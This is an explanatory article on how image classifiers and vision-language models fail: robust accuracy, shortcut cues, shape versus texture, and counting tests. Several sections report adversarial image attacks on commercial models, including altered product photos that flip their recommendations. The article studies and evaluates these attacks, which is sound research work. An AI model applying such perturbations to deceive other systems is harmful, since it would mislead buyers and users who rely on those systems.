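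Robust accuracy is difficult to measure because nobody can try every permitted change. A tester searches for changes that cause errors and counts the pictures for which the search finds none. A better search might have found some, so the measured figure is an upper limit on the true one.

Several early defences looked better than they were for this reason. They made the slopes useless to the search, for example by processing the picture in abrupt steps or adding a random element, but other search methods could still find harmful changes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called this "obfuscated gradients" in 2018 (a gradient is the set of slopes). Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) write in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* that new defences either soon fail against attackers who adapt to them or cover only a narrow set of attacks. A supplier's robust accuracy figure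 means little unless the testers knew how the defence worked and tried to get round it.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, makes such figures easier to compare by using AutoAttack, a standard set of four searches. Its best-known task uses CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures in ten categories such as "horse" and "ship", with a limit of 8/255. In 2024, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues raised the highest robust accuracy on this task from about 71% to 73.71% (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*). Their network scored 93.68% on unaltered pictures, where the best ordinary networks score nearly 100%, so the protection came with a loss of about six points. Later entries on the leaderboard may have passed their record.

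### What more computing power would buy

Bartoldson's team wanted to know whether larger networks and more training pictures would close the remaining gap. They trained networks of eight sizes on artificial CIFAR-10 pictures of varying quality and fitted formulas to the results. For pictures of ideal quality, one formula is

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

Here *N* is the number of adjustable values in the network, *D* is the number of training pictures, and the experiments determine the other quantities. As *N* and *D* grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but *E* remains however much a developer spends. The team converted this remaining loss into an accuracy of about 90%.

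Even approaching that ceiling would be impractical with current methods. The team estimated that it would take about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation used for their best network. Extrapolating that far is uncertain, and the results come from one family of networks and one collection of small pictures. They support the conclusion that scaling up current methods is a poor route to robustness more strongly than they support a ceiling of exactly 90%.

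Three of the researchers then tried to classify the altered versions of the 2,629 test pictures, out of 10,000, on which their best network had failed. Their average accuracy was about 25% lower than on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their average over the whole test would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling for machines.

Some of the altered pictures no longer showed what their labels named. The team classed 727 of the 2,629 as invalid, using answers from three people and GPT-4. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people saw the same wrong object as the network, such as a different animal, so a recogniser that sees as people do could not score 100% on this test.

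Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%. Both scores rise by about six points, so the gap stays at 17 points. The invalid pictures therefore explain why neither score reaches 100%, but not why the network does worse than people.

The human figure of 90.46% has two weaknesses. It comes from only three raters, all from the research team, and, as Bartoldson's team point out, the changes were chosen to mislead the network. Measuring true human robust accuracy would require searching for the changes that most mislead people, and the result could be well below 90.46%.

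### How far such changes sway people

Elsayed and colleagues (2018), cited by Bartoldson and colleagues, used ordinary networks to compute changes that also misled people who had little time to look. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) found that changes that fool networks can also bias people's choices, though this is a much weaker effect than a network confidently labelling a changed image "ostrich".

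The changes themselves may explain why people are not immune to them. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) describes using several networks to compute changes to the same picture, then averaging those changes. Each change alone looks like noise, but the average can show a recognisable shape, such as a frog. A person glancing at the altered picture might pick up a faint trace of that shape. The paper does not rule out other reasons why the changes affect networks.

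In the CIFAR-10 study, the best network misclassified all 2,629 altered pictures. The estimate of 90.46% implies that people got about 64% of them right, and GPT-4 got 44%. This comparison favours people, because the researchers selected pictures on which the network had failed, but the changes still affected the network far more than they affected people.

According to Bartoldson's team, Gaziv and colleagues (2023) found that people are easier to mislead when the changes are made using a network trained to resist such changes. Extra viewing time may not help. This is probably because the training removes weaknesses peculiar to the network, so changes that still fool it must alter cues that people also use. If so, robust training makes a network's cues more like a person's, even though its score remains lower.

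### Current commercial models

Vision-language models now on sale still have this weakness. In August 2026, Jia, Qin and colleagues tested five of them in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026). Without access to the models' inner workings, the researchers altered 1,000 photographs so that a model would describe a different picture that they had chosen. No pixel value changed by more than 16/255, about 6% of the range from black to white. The attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time on average. The success rate was lowest for GPT-5.6 Luna, at 55.7%, and highest for Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 81.2%. For Claude Opus 5 it was 75.6%.

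The models answer in sentences instead of choosing from a list, so Jia and colleagues measured success by comparing descriptions. Each model described the altered photograph and the chosen picture in at most 25 words. GPT-4o then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating of 0.5 or more counted as a success.

That threshold strongly affects the result. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates at four thresholds for attacks on earlier models, with the same limit of 16/255. The table gives the rates for three of those models, in per cent.

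| Similarity needed | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75.4 | 94.2 | 84.4 |
| 0.5 | 44.5 | 76.8 | 50.8 |
| 0.7 | 26.8 | 58.5 | 32.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.8 | 12.1 | 4.0 |

At a threshold of 0.9, the success rate was 15% or less on every commercial model and reached 18.3% on one open model. The judge was told to give scores from 0.5 to 0.7 for the same subject with details missing or a different perspective, and scores near 1 for almost identical meaning. The strictest threshold is therefore too strict for measuring misrecognition. If the chosen picture shows a brown terrier running across wet sand and the model describes a photograph of a bus as "a dog on a beach", the attack may fail at 0.9 even though the model has not recognised the bus.

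The permitted size of the change matters just as much. Yuan and colleagues found that, on 100 pairs of pictures, the average success rate over the three models was 4.0% at a limit of 4/255, 28.3% at 8/255, 60.0% at 16/255 and 80.0% at 32/255. A buyer who reads that attacks "succeed two times in three" needs both the limit and the threshold to interpret that figure. Letting the models reason before answering made little difference, perhaps because the change affects how a model takes in the picture, before any reasoning starts. GPT-5.4's rate was 46.1% with reasoning and 44.5% without.

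It is harder to make a model give a particular wrong answer than to make it miss the right one. Zhang's team, from ETH Zurich, made 90 pictures by altering photographs of ten public figures by at most 8/255, then asked four models to identify the person in each. The models named the person the researchers had chosen in 22 to 54% of cases, but failed to name the person shown in 84 to 96%. Success rates like those in the table may therefore understate how often recognition fails. A tester also needs the models' scores on the unaltered photographs to know how much of the failure the changes caused, though those scores are probably high for people this famous.

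None of these success rates comes with a human score for comparison. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that even changes of 4/255 or 8/255 can leave visible traces in a sharp picture, so changes of 16/255 are sometimes visible too. People would probably still recognise nearly all the photographs, but anyone using the results to compare people with machines should check this first.

When Yuan's team slightly smoothed the altered pictures, the attack's success rate fell from about 82% to 29% against Claude Opus 4.6 and from 43% to 3% against GPT-5.4. JPEG compression made almost no difference. Earlier defences have been broken, so smoothing may not work as well against an attacker who expects it.

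### Whether the worst case matters for ordinary recognition

Someone who only wants a system to sort holiday photographs can reasonably ignore these tests. A camera will almost never produce a harmful pattern by accident, so low robust accuracy is a poor guide to how many of those photographs the system will get wrong. Choosing a more robust system could even increase the errors, since Bartoldson's best network lost about six points of accuracy on unaltered pictures. Taori and colleagues also found that most robustness methods don't help much on newly collected pictures.

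The comparison with people is also unequal. A program can calculate how a network's output responds to small changes in its input, and use this to find the changes that most easily cause errors. Nobody can do the same with a brain, so people may be vulnerable to changes that no experiment has found. The evidence supports the claim that changes that fool networks mostly don't fool people, but it does not show that people would withstand changes chosen just as precisely to fool them.

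When someone can gain from a system's errors, its average error rate on photographs that haven't been altered to cause errors is the wrong figure to rely on. Zhang's team showed six models photographs of two watches, one priced at $50 and the other at $440, and all six recommended the more expensive one. After the researchers altered the photograph of the cheaper watch, all six recommended that one instead. A dishonest seller has a reason to do the same, and could test several versions in private and publish only the one that worked. Under those conditions, it would be misleading to claim that the system recognises products as well as a person does.

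Even if no attacker exists, worst-case failures bear on whether a machine recognises things by the same means as people. If a change of less than two steps per value turns a network's answer into "ostrich", the answer must depend on patterns that hardly influence people. A failure at 1/255 is strong evidence that the network and people use different means, but at 8/255 on the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10, some failures show only that the picture has come to look like something else.

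A buyer who expects tampering should ask for the system's robust accuracy, which is its accuracy on pictures altered to cause errors. The alterations should be small enough that people still recognise nearly every picture. The buyer should also have several people label the altered pictures without knowing the original labels. A picture that most of them also get wrong should not count against the machine.

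## Finding out which cues the system uses

Errors such as "ostrich" don't show which patterns in the picture the network was using. To find out, a tester has to guess at a cue, then alter pictures to change that cue and as little else as possible.

Psychologists once had to find out which cues a horse was using. In the early 1900s, Clever Hans of Berlin seemed to solve sums by tapping out the answers with his hoof, and a commission of experts apparently confirmed it. Oskar Pfungst (1911) then had people ask Hans questions to which they did not know the answers, and Hans failed. He had been responding to slight cues in the questioner's posture, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts. Testing him on more sums would not have revealed this as long as every questioner knew the answer.

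### Three ways to test for a cue

A tester can put two cues in conflict, for example in a picture with the outline of a kettle and the surface of a woollen jumper. The classifier's answer shows which cue had more influence. It doesn't show that the classifier ignores the other cue, or that it needs the more influential one for ordinary photographs, where the two agree. The result also depends on how strongly each cue appears. If the outline is faint and the wool fills the whole picture, the test is biased towards texture.

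A tester can instead remove one cue and measure how far accuracy falls. A classifier that stops recognising kettles in black and white was relying on colour. If accuracy doesn't fall, the classifier may still use colour when it is available and rely on shape when it isn't. Most ways of removing a cue also damage other cues or leave odd marks, so accuracy may fall partly because the picture looks strange.

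The tester can also change the object and keep its surroundings, by putting a saucepan where the kettle stood or removing the kettle's spout. If the classifier still answers "kettle", its answer did not depend on the part that changed, but the test doesn't show which of the remaining cues produced it. The change must also be easy for people to see.

### Tags, places and hospitals

One early case came from PASCAL VOC, an object-recognition competition. The organisers had collected the pictures automatically from Flickr, and many of the horse photographs carried a copyright tag. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) reported a classifier that recognised horses almost perfectly by relying on the tag. The test pictures came from the same source and had the tags too, so the high score did not reveal the problem.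 According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither the organisers nor the competitors noticed the tags for many years.

A heat map, which marks the parts of a picture that contributed most to an answer, can expose such a rule from a single photograph. The map suggests which cue the system uses, and the tester can confirm it by altering pictures. If the system stops answering "horse" when the tester erases the tag, and starts answering "horse" when the tester pastes the tag onto a photograph of a car, the tag is responsible.

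A recogniser can use the background of a picture to identify the animal in it. Camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically, stay in one spot, so thousands of pictures from the same camera show the same rocks and bushes. If one animal visits a particular camera far more than others do, those bushes predict the animal. When the pictures are divided at random, the same bushes appear in both the training set and the test set, so the background remains a useful cue in the test. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), by Beery and colleagues, reviewed earlier work on camera-trap pictures, including a system with 94.9% accuracy on photographs from the Serengeti, and noted that none of the studies had reported results for places absent from the training data.

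Beery and colleagues assembled pictures from cameras in the southwestern United States to test whether classifiers could recognise animals in unfamiliar places, and the classifiers had trouble. They may have relied on the background, but a new place changes other things as well. *WildIng* (2026), which uses the same collection to study this problem, describes poor light at night, motion blur, plants in front of the animals and animals very close to the lens. All of these may vary between cameras. Cutting the animals out and placing them on backgrounds from other cameras would separate the effect of the background from the effects of these other differences.

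Zech and colleagues (2018) and DeGrave and colleagues (2021) found that some chest X-ray models had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of such failures, describes models for diagnosing pneumonia or dementia that relied on hospital identifiers or image quality.

A system can score well by recognising which hospital a scan came from instead of signs of disease. Suppose a collection has 1,000 scans from hospital A, 900 of which show pneumonia, and 1,000 from hospital B, 100 of which do. A rule that answers "pneumonia" for every scan from A and "healthy" for every scan from B is right for 1,800 of the 2,000 scans. It scores 90% without using the lungs at all, and would score about the same on any test set drawn from the two hospitals in the same way.

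The rule is useless in a third hospital, but a tester can expose it without going there. The rule gets all 100 healthy patients at A and all 100 sick patients at B wrong, so splitting the results by hospital and diagnosis reveals the problem. This check requires no altered pictures, only enough patients of each kind and a tester who thinks to split the results by hospital.

### Shape against texture

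Tags and hospitals are cues that happen to work in a particular collection. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) asked more generally whether networks recognise everyday objects by their shape or their texture (surface patterns such as fur). They made pictures that combined the shape of one category with the texture of another, using style transfer, in which a program repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another.

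One well-known test image shows a cat with the skin of an elephant. People see a cat, but a standard ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" 63.9%, "indri" (a lemur) 26.4% and "black swan" 9.6%, leaving almost nothing for the several cat breeds among ImageNet's categories. Across the whole set of images, networks trained on ImageNet mostly relied on texture, while people mostly relied on shape.

Researchers usually summarise such a test by the shape share, the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either cue. Suppose a network gives the shape's category for 20 of 100 pictures, the texture's category for 60 and an unrelated category for 20. Its shape share is 20/80, or 25%. The calculation leaves out the 20 unrelated answers, so a network that names neither object in most of the pictures can have the same shape share as one that always names one of the two. Testers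 should therefore also report the number of unrelated answers.

When the team trained the same network design on a repainted version of ImageNet, in which texture no longer reliably indicated the category, the network learned to use shape. The preference for texture therefore did not come from the design alone.

For several years many researchers treated it as settled that networks see texture and people see shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, challenged this on three grounds:

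- The "texture" was not pure. Repainting a boat with the texture of a chair also brought over colours and recognisable bits of chair, so a network that answered "chair" may have been responding to small shapes.
- The texture covered the whole picture. In a picture of an aeroplane repainted with a clock, clock patterns filled the sky as well as the plane. Networks that add up local evidence from every position would find far more evidence for "clock".
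- People answered by clicking on icons, which were silhouettes of the objects. This may have encouraged them to match shapes, especially when they were unsure.

The first two objections make it doubtful that texture is the right name for the cue the networks followed. They don't explain as well why people differed from the networks, since people saw the same impure textures over the same backgrounds and still mostly answered by shape. The icons could explain part of that difference, because only people used them. Icons alone seem unlikely to make someone call an elephant a cat, but finding out how much they mattered would require repeating the test with a neutral list of names.

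Burgert and colleagues also object to conflict tests in general. A network may follow texture in such a test because the texture is more conspicuous there, even if it relies mainly on other cues in ordinary photographs.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert's team therefore removed cues instead of setting them against each other. They removed texture by smoothing out fine detail with a filter that keeps strong edges, and colour by turning the pictures grey. They removed shape by cutting each picture into squares and shuffling them. Shuffling nine squares destroys the overall outline but leaves parts such as a wheel or a head mostly intact. Shuffling 36 breaks up the parts too, which removes what the team calls local shape.

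They used 50 pictures from each of 16 everyday categories. Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any picture, for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern. They chose from an alphabetical list of names, which avoided the problem with icons, or clicked a button marked "not clear". The measure was the share of accuracy that survived:

$$\text{retained accuracy}=\frac{\text{accuracy with the cue removed}}{\text{accuracy on the original pictures}}$$

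The table gives accuracy on the original pictures, then retained accuracy, as percentages. The two ResNet-50 networks have the same design, but one was trained with a basic procedure and the other with a more elaborate modern one.

| | Original pictures | Without outline (9 squares) | Without local shape (36 squares) | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
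| ResNet-50, basic training | 95.4 | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 93.1 | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 85.6 | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.0 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| DeiT | 93.2 | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| CLIP | 93.6 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape, while people kept 76% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that networks of this type rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture.

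These figures support the first half of that conclusion less firmly than they seem to, because one cue was removed more thoroughly than the other. In the team's measurements on 800 ImageNet pictures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling 36 squares left about 18% of the shape. A network that relies equally on both cues will probably still do worse after losing four-fifths of one than after losing half of the other. The team acknowledges that its methods only reduce a cue, and that shuffling adds artificial edges. A further experiment, in which the team removed two cues at once, provides stronger support. Networks did best when only shape was left, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour.

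Comparing people and networks under the same removal avoids the problem of unequal strength, and the results partly support the older claim. When texture was removed, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the standard ResNet-50 lost about 20%. The network therefore depended on texture far more than people did, although it also depended on local shape. People did not depend much on the outline in these pictures either, since they lost less than 4% when it was removed.

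The choice of pictures matters too. Burgert's team used those that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, with a few added by hand for aeroplanes, knives and ovens. Such pictures probably show the object clearly, with several cues that point to the same answer, so a network can still recognise the object when one cue is removed. On ordinary, less clear photographs, the same network might keep much less than 80% of its accuracy without texture. The selection can't explain the fall to 28%, because it favoured the network.

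Newer systems did much better. Modern training alone raised the share of accuracy that the ResNet-50 retained without local shape from 28% to 62%, and CLIP was within three percentage points of people in all four columns of retained accuracy. Some of this improvement may come from certain modern training methods that use cut-up or partly covered pictures, which resemble the shuffled ones in the test. EfficientNet kept only 24% despite its recent design. The claim that networks rely on texture and people on shape is therefore too broad for 2026, at least for clear pictures of everyday things.

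Networks of the same design can also rely on different cues in different fields. When the team trained ResNet-50 networks on medical pictures, removing colour harmed performance more than removing any other cue in most of the collections. For networks trained on aerial and satellite photographs, removing texture did the most harm. Relying on texture is reasonable there, since a wheat field seen from above has no distinctive outline. So a supplier can't use results from household photographs to predict which cues a medical scanner's software relies on.

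A shift towards the cues humans use also doesn't ensure that a network copes better with new kinds of pictures. Burgert and colleagues cite Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), who found that neither a shape bias nor a texture bias reliably predicts how well a network does on them.

### Animals with an extra leg

Because vision-language models learn from text as well as pictures, they can also answer questions about a picture from prior knowledge. A model that recognises a dog can say it has four legs without using the part of the picture that shows them. To detect this, testers change the number of legs in the picture and keep the rest of the dog the same.

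In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered seven kinds of familiar picture, including animals with an extra leg, shoes with an extra stripe in the logo, flags with a missing star and chessboards with an extra row. They tested five leading models of the time, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All five scored 100% on 66 unaltered pictures. On the altered ones they averaged 17.05% overall and 2.1% on the animals, and about three-quarters of all their answers would have been right for the familiar version.

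People could usually see the extra legs when they had enough time. Seventy-eight volunteers each looked at ten of the animal pictures, half of them altered. Those who saw each picture for two seconds were right on 93.75% of the altered ones (75 of 80 answers). Those who saw each picture for a fifth of a second were right on only 50%, and about a third of their answers gave the usual number of legs. Expectation therefore also misleads people when they see a picture only briefly.

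The background contributed to the models' errors. When Vo and colleagues removed it, for example by showing an animal's legs without most of its body, average accuracy rose from 17% to 38%. Asking the models to rely only on what was visible added 1.9 percentage points, and asking them to check their answers added 2.7. GPT-5, tested later, averaged 30.7%, with 84.7% on counting chess pieces but only 4.8% on the animals.

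The team also looked for where the information gets lost. In one small model, they trained a simple classifier on the output of the part that processes the picture. The classifier could distinguish four-legged from five-legged animals 95% of the time, while the complete model was at chance and nearly always answered "four". The team attributes this to the language part overriding evidence from the vision part. But if only the five-legged pictures were edited, to add the extra leg, the classifier may have responded to traces of the editing rather than the number of legs.

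The 17% average also overstates how much of the problem is prior knowledge. Some tasks were hard in themselves, such as counting the lines on a Go board enlarged from the usual 19 in each direction. A model that answers "19" may be unable to count 20 thin lines. The animals are better evidence because five is a small number, and Moondream, a small model that counts by marking the position of each item, got 74% of them right.

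### CounterCount

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) designed a larger test with mostly small counts, so that a wrong answer would seldom be due to poor counting. The test has 554 pairs of pictures that differ in one count, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. The pairs cover 379 subjects in 17 categories, from insects to logos. An image generator made each ordinary picture and then edited it, and the researchers checked every pair by hand. Each question had four possible answers, including the usual number and the number in the altered picture.

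People scored 98.9% on the ordinary pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones, while 16 vision-language models averaged 91.6% and 49.5%. The models gave the usual number for 39.1% of the altered pictures and another wrong number for 11.4%, so the usual number made up 77% of their errors. If the models were simply bad at counting, their errors would have been spread more evenly over the three wrong answers.

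A little algebra shows why nobody could have discovered this from the ordinary pictures. Suppose that a model gives the usual number without counting for a share *r* of the pictures, and counts the rest with accuracy *c*. The usual number is always right on an ordinary picture and always wrong on an altered one, so

$$\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}=r+(1-r)\,c\qquad\text{acc}_{\text{altered}}=(1-r)\,c$$

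A score of 91.6% on ordinary pictures could come from a model that always counts and is right 91.6% of the time (*r* = 0), or from one that recalls the usual number for 91.6% of the pictures and miscounts the rest. Testing more ordinary pictures would narrow the margin of error without distinguishing between the two. Subtracting the score on altered pictures from the score on ordinary ones gives *r*, the share of pictures for which the model recalls the usual number, as 91.6% − 49.5% = 42.1%. The accuracy when counting, *c*, is then about 85%. This assumes that altered pictures are no harder to count. The estimate of *r* is close to the 39.1% of altered pictures for which the models actually gave the usual number.

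Scores on the ordinary pictures are also a poor guide to which model is better at reporting what is in an altered one. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on the ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on the altered ones, where Gemma-4-31B, an openly available model, scored 64.6%.

### How good the human score was

In CounterCount, twenty-five people answered each question and their most common answer counted as the human one, whereas each model answered alone. Voting hides individual mistakes. If each person were right 70% of the time and their mistakes were independent, a majority of 25 would still be right on about 98% of the pictures. Real mistakes tend to fall on the same pictures, so voting helps less than that, but the human score of 97.5% is still probably higher than a typical person's.

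Screening raised the human score further. To take part, people had to get at least 87.5% right on trial questions about ten pictures, six of them altered. Anyone who tended to give the usual number would have failed, and those who passed had just learned that a cat in this test may have three legs, while the models were tested without any such warning.

Alzahrani and colleagues tested whether a warning would close the gap by telling the models that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what they saw. Accuracy on the altered pictures rose by 4.3 points to 53.8%. A new group of people given the same instruction scored 97.8%, hardly different from before, so the lack of a warning explains little of the gap. The earlier study gives a rough idea of how much voting and screening raised the human score, because its volunteers answered individually and without a trial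 round. They scored 93.75% on animals only, but this suggests that a fairer human baseline for CounterCount would be a few points lower and still far above the models.

### Reasoning, and parts that are missing

Alzahrani and colleagues ran the main test with the models' reasoning switched off. When they turned it on for four of the models, a small and a large one from each of two open families, accuracy on the altered pictures rose by an average of 3.8 points. They did not try this with Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Luna, the two commercial models in the study, so the scores for those two may understate their accuracy with reasoning on.

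Vo and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the length of a model's reasoning, up to about 40% on some of the questions, and then fell. This doesn't establish that long reasoning causes errors, because a model may reason longer about the pictures that are hardest for it.

Blurring everything except the parts to be counted added 4.3 points, which suggests that recognising the subject triggers some of the wrong answers. The wording of the question mattered less, as replacing "parrot" with "animal" hardly changed the results.

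Models gave the usual number for 22 to 36% of the pictures in which the researchers had added parts, such as two extra tails, but for 64 to 67% of those in which they had removed parts, such as one of a dog's legs. The higher figure matters because many inspection jobs consist of noticing that a bolt, a label or a wheel nut is missing. A model could score very well on photographs of complete products and still report a missing nut as present. Its developers would find this out only by testing it on products with the nut removed and scoring those photographs separately.

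## Why training favours cues that people do not rely on

A developer who trains a classifier to recognise kettles supplies labelled pictures but doesn't specify which part of each picture the label refers to. Training strengthens whatever reduces the network's errors on those pictures, so if stoves predict the label "kettle", the network learns to rely on stoves just as it would on spouts. A test using pictures from the same source can't reveal this, because its kettles stand on stoves too.

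There is more than one reason a network might learn a shortcut that can pass the usual test when it could have learned the rule people use. Whether more data would help depends on which reason applies.

### When the shortcut scores higher

Sometimes the shortcut is the more accurate rule on the benchmark. Suppose a collection has 1,000 pictures, half of kettles and half of teapots. The object's shape indicates the right category in only 90% of them, because some objects are partly hidden or face an awkward way. The background, a stove or a table, indicates the right category in 95%. If the two cues go wrong independently within each category, the pictures divide as follows.

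| | Background right | Background wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shape right | 855 | 45 |
| Shape wrong | 95 | 5 |

Shape and background conflict in 140 pictures, and the background is right in 95 of those. The best rule is therefore to follow the background every time, which scores 95% on the benchmark, while a rule based on shape scores 90%. If the classifier is then used in a place where kettles and teapots are equally common on stoves and tables, the background rule falls to 50%, while the shape rule still scores 90%.

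D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call such failures structural, because a classifier can't get the best benchmark score without using the misleading cue. One of their examples is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph didn't show, so ignoring the marks would have lowered the score. But a classifier meant to help with diagnosis will be given photographs taken before anyone has marked the lesion.

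Suppose there is a third cue, such as surface texture, that is also right 90% of the time and is independent of the other two. The best rule is now to go with the majority of the cues, which scores 98.1% on the benchmark. This rule still scores 90% when the background becomes useless, because shape and texture decide the answer whenever they agree. A classifier that used every available cue would therefore have some protection against losing one, but training often doesn't produce such a classifier.

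### Rules that score the same

In other cases, several rules fit the benchmark equally well. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but performed at chance when position no longer indicated the category. It had learned to classify the pictures by position, whereas people classify them by shape.

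Geirhos's team sorts decision rules by the tests they pass. The table applies this to the stars and moons.

| Kind of rule | Example | Training pictures | Same-source test | Test with new positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | Answer "star" if any pixel is white | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Overfitted | Look up a stored copy of the picture | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Shortcut | Go by the object's position | Passes | Passes | Fails |
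| Intended | Go by the object's shape | Passes | Passes | Passes |

A network that counted white pixels would also do well on the benchmark, since the moons were smaller than the stars. It would pass the test with new positions but fail one with new sizes. So passing one changed test rules out only the shortcut that the test breaks, and the network may still be using another shortcut instead of the intended rule.

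The network's design gave each pixel its own adjustable weights, which made position easier to use than shape, even though position was no better a cue in the training pictures. According to Geirhos's team, a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same filters across the whole image.

### A preference for simple cues

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested what happens when an easy cue and a hard one both predict the label. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, with every 0 paired with a car and every 1 with a truck. The photographs alone would have been nearly enough to predict the label, since GoogLeNet scored 95.4% at telling the cars from the trucks.

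Four networks, including GoogLeNet, scored 100% on pictures that each joined a digit to a photograph of a car or truck. To see which half the networks used, the team shuffled the digits among the test pictures, and the networks' answers became unrelated to the correct labels. Shuffling the photographs made no difference. The networks had learned nothing useful about cars and trucks, and would label a car as a truck if it was paired with a 1.

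Part of the reason may be how training measures error. With the usual measure, the push to raise the right category's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network already gives that category. With two categories, *p* starts at about 0.5. Once the digit alone has raised *p* to 0.999, the push is 500 times weaker, so the network has little pressure to learn the harder cue. Geirhos and his co-authors also note that this measure encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

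The preference can also make a network worse on the benchmark itself. Shah's team defines a cue as simple if a classifier needs few dividing points to use it. The classifier needs only one if one category has low values and the other has high ones, but six if the categories alternate in seven bands along the scale. In one experiment, the simple cue was right 95% of the time and several seven-band cues were right every time. Networks trained without the simple cue scored 100% on the test. Networks trained with it relied on it alone and scored about 95%, although the team tried many training settings. These networks got 98% or more of the training examples right, so they had probably memorised most of the exceptions to the simple cue instead of learning the cues that explained them.

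All of this data was at least partly artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the preference causes failures more widely. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) say researchers used such data because there was no general definition of a "feature". They supply one and establish the preference more rigorously, but only for networks with one layer between input and output.

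Networks trained on real photographs don't seem to depend on a single cue. In cue-removal tests by Burgert and colleagues, the standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy without texture and 92% without colour. Two cues in an ordinary photograph usually differ much less in difficulty than a digit and a truck do, so networks probably favour the easier cue less strongly.

### Equal scores from different networks

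If many rules fit the benchmark, chance may affect which one a network learns. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many classifiers that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets a program's random choices, such as the network's starting values. They also took a larger network already trained on 300 million pictures and finished training it on ImageNet 30 separate times, with different random choices each time.

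The table shows average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation in brackets (roughly how far a typical network was from the average). The corrupted pictures are from ImageNet-C at the strongest setting.

| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | Larger network, 300 million extra pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
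| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Two ResNet-50 networks with the same ImageNet score could easily be five points apart on pixelated pictures. ImageNet scores did not reliably predict which networks would do better on corrupted pictures. Similarly, ten versions of a model that detects eye disease in diabetics, trained from different random starting values, varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. A buyer therefore can't assume that a retrained model will handle poor pictures as well as the previous version did, even if its benchmark score is unchanged.

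Random choices, however, explain only a small part of the overall failure. The ResNet-50 networks lost 56 points on average when the pictures were pixelated, and individual networks typically differed from the average by 2.4 points. On ObjectNet they all did about equally badly. A failure that 50 networks share must come mostly from their common design, training method and data. Chance had more influence on individual answers. Two ResNet-50 networks gave different answers for 51% of ObjectNet's pictures, compared with 25% of ImageNet pictures from the same categories, though some increase is expected when both networks make more errors.

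### Predictive patterns that people don't see

People can see stoves and copyright tags, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that pictures also contain predictive patterns too faint for people to notice. Networks learn these patterns because, as with any other cue, learning them reduces errors. An attacker can reverse such a pattern with a tiny change to the picture.

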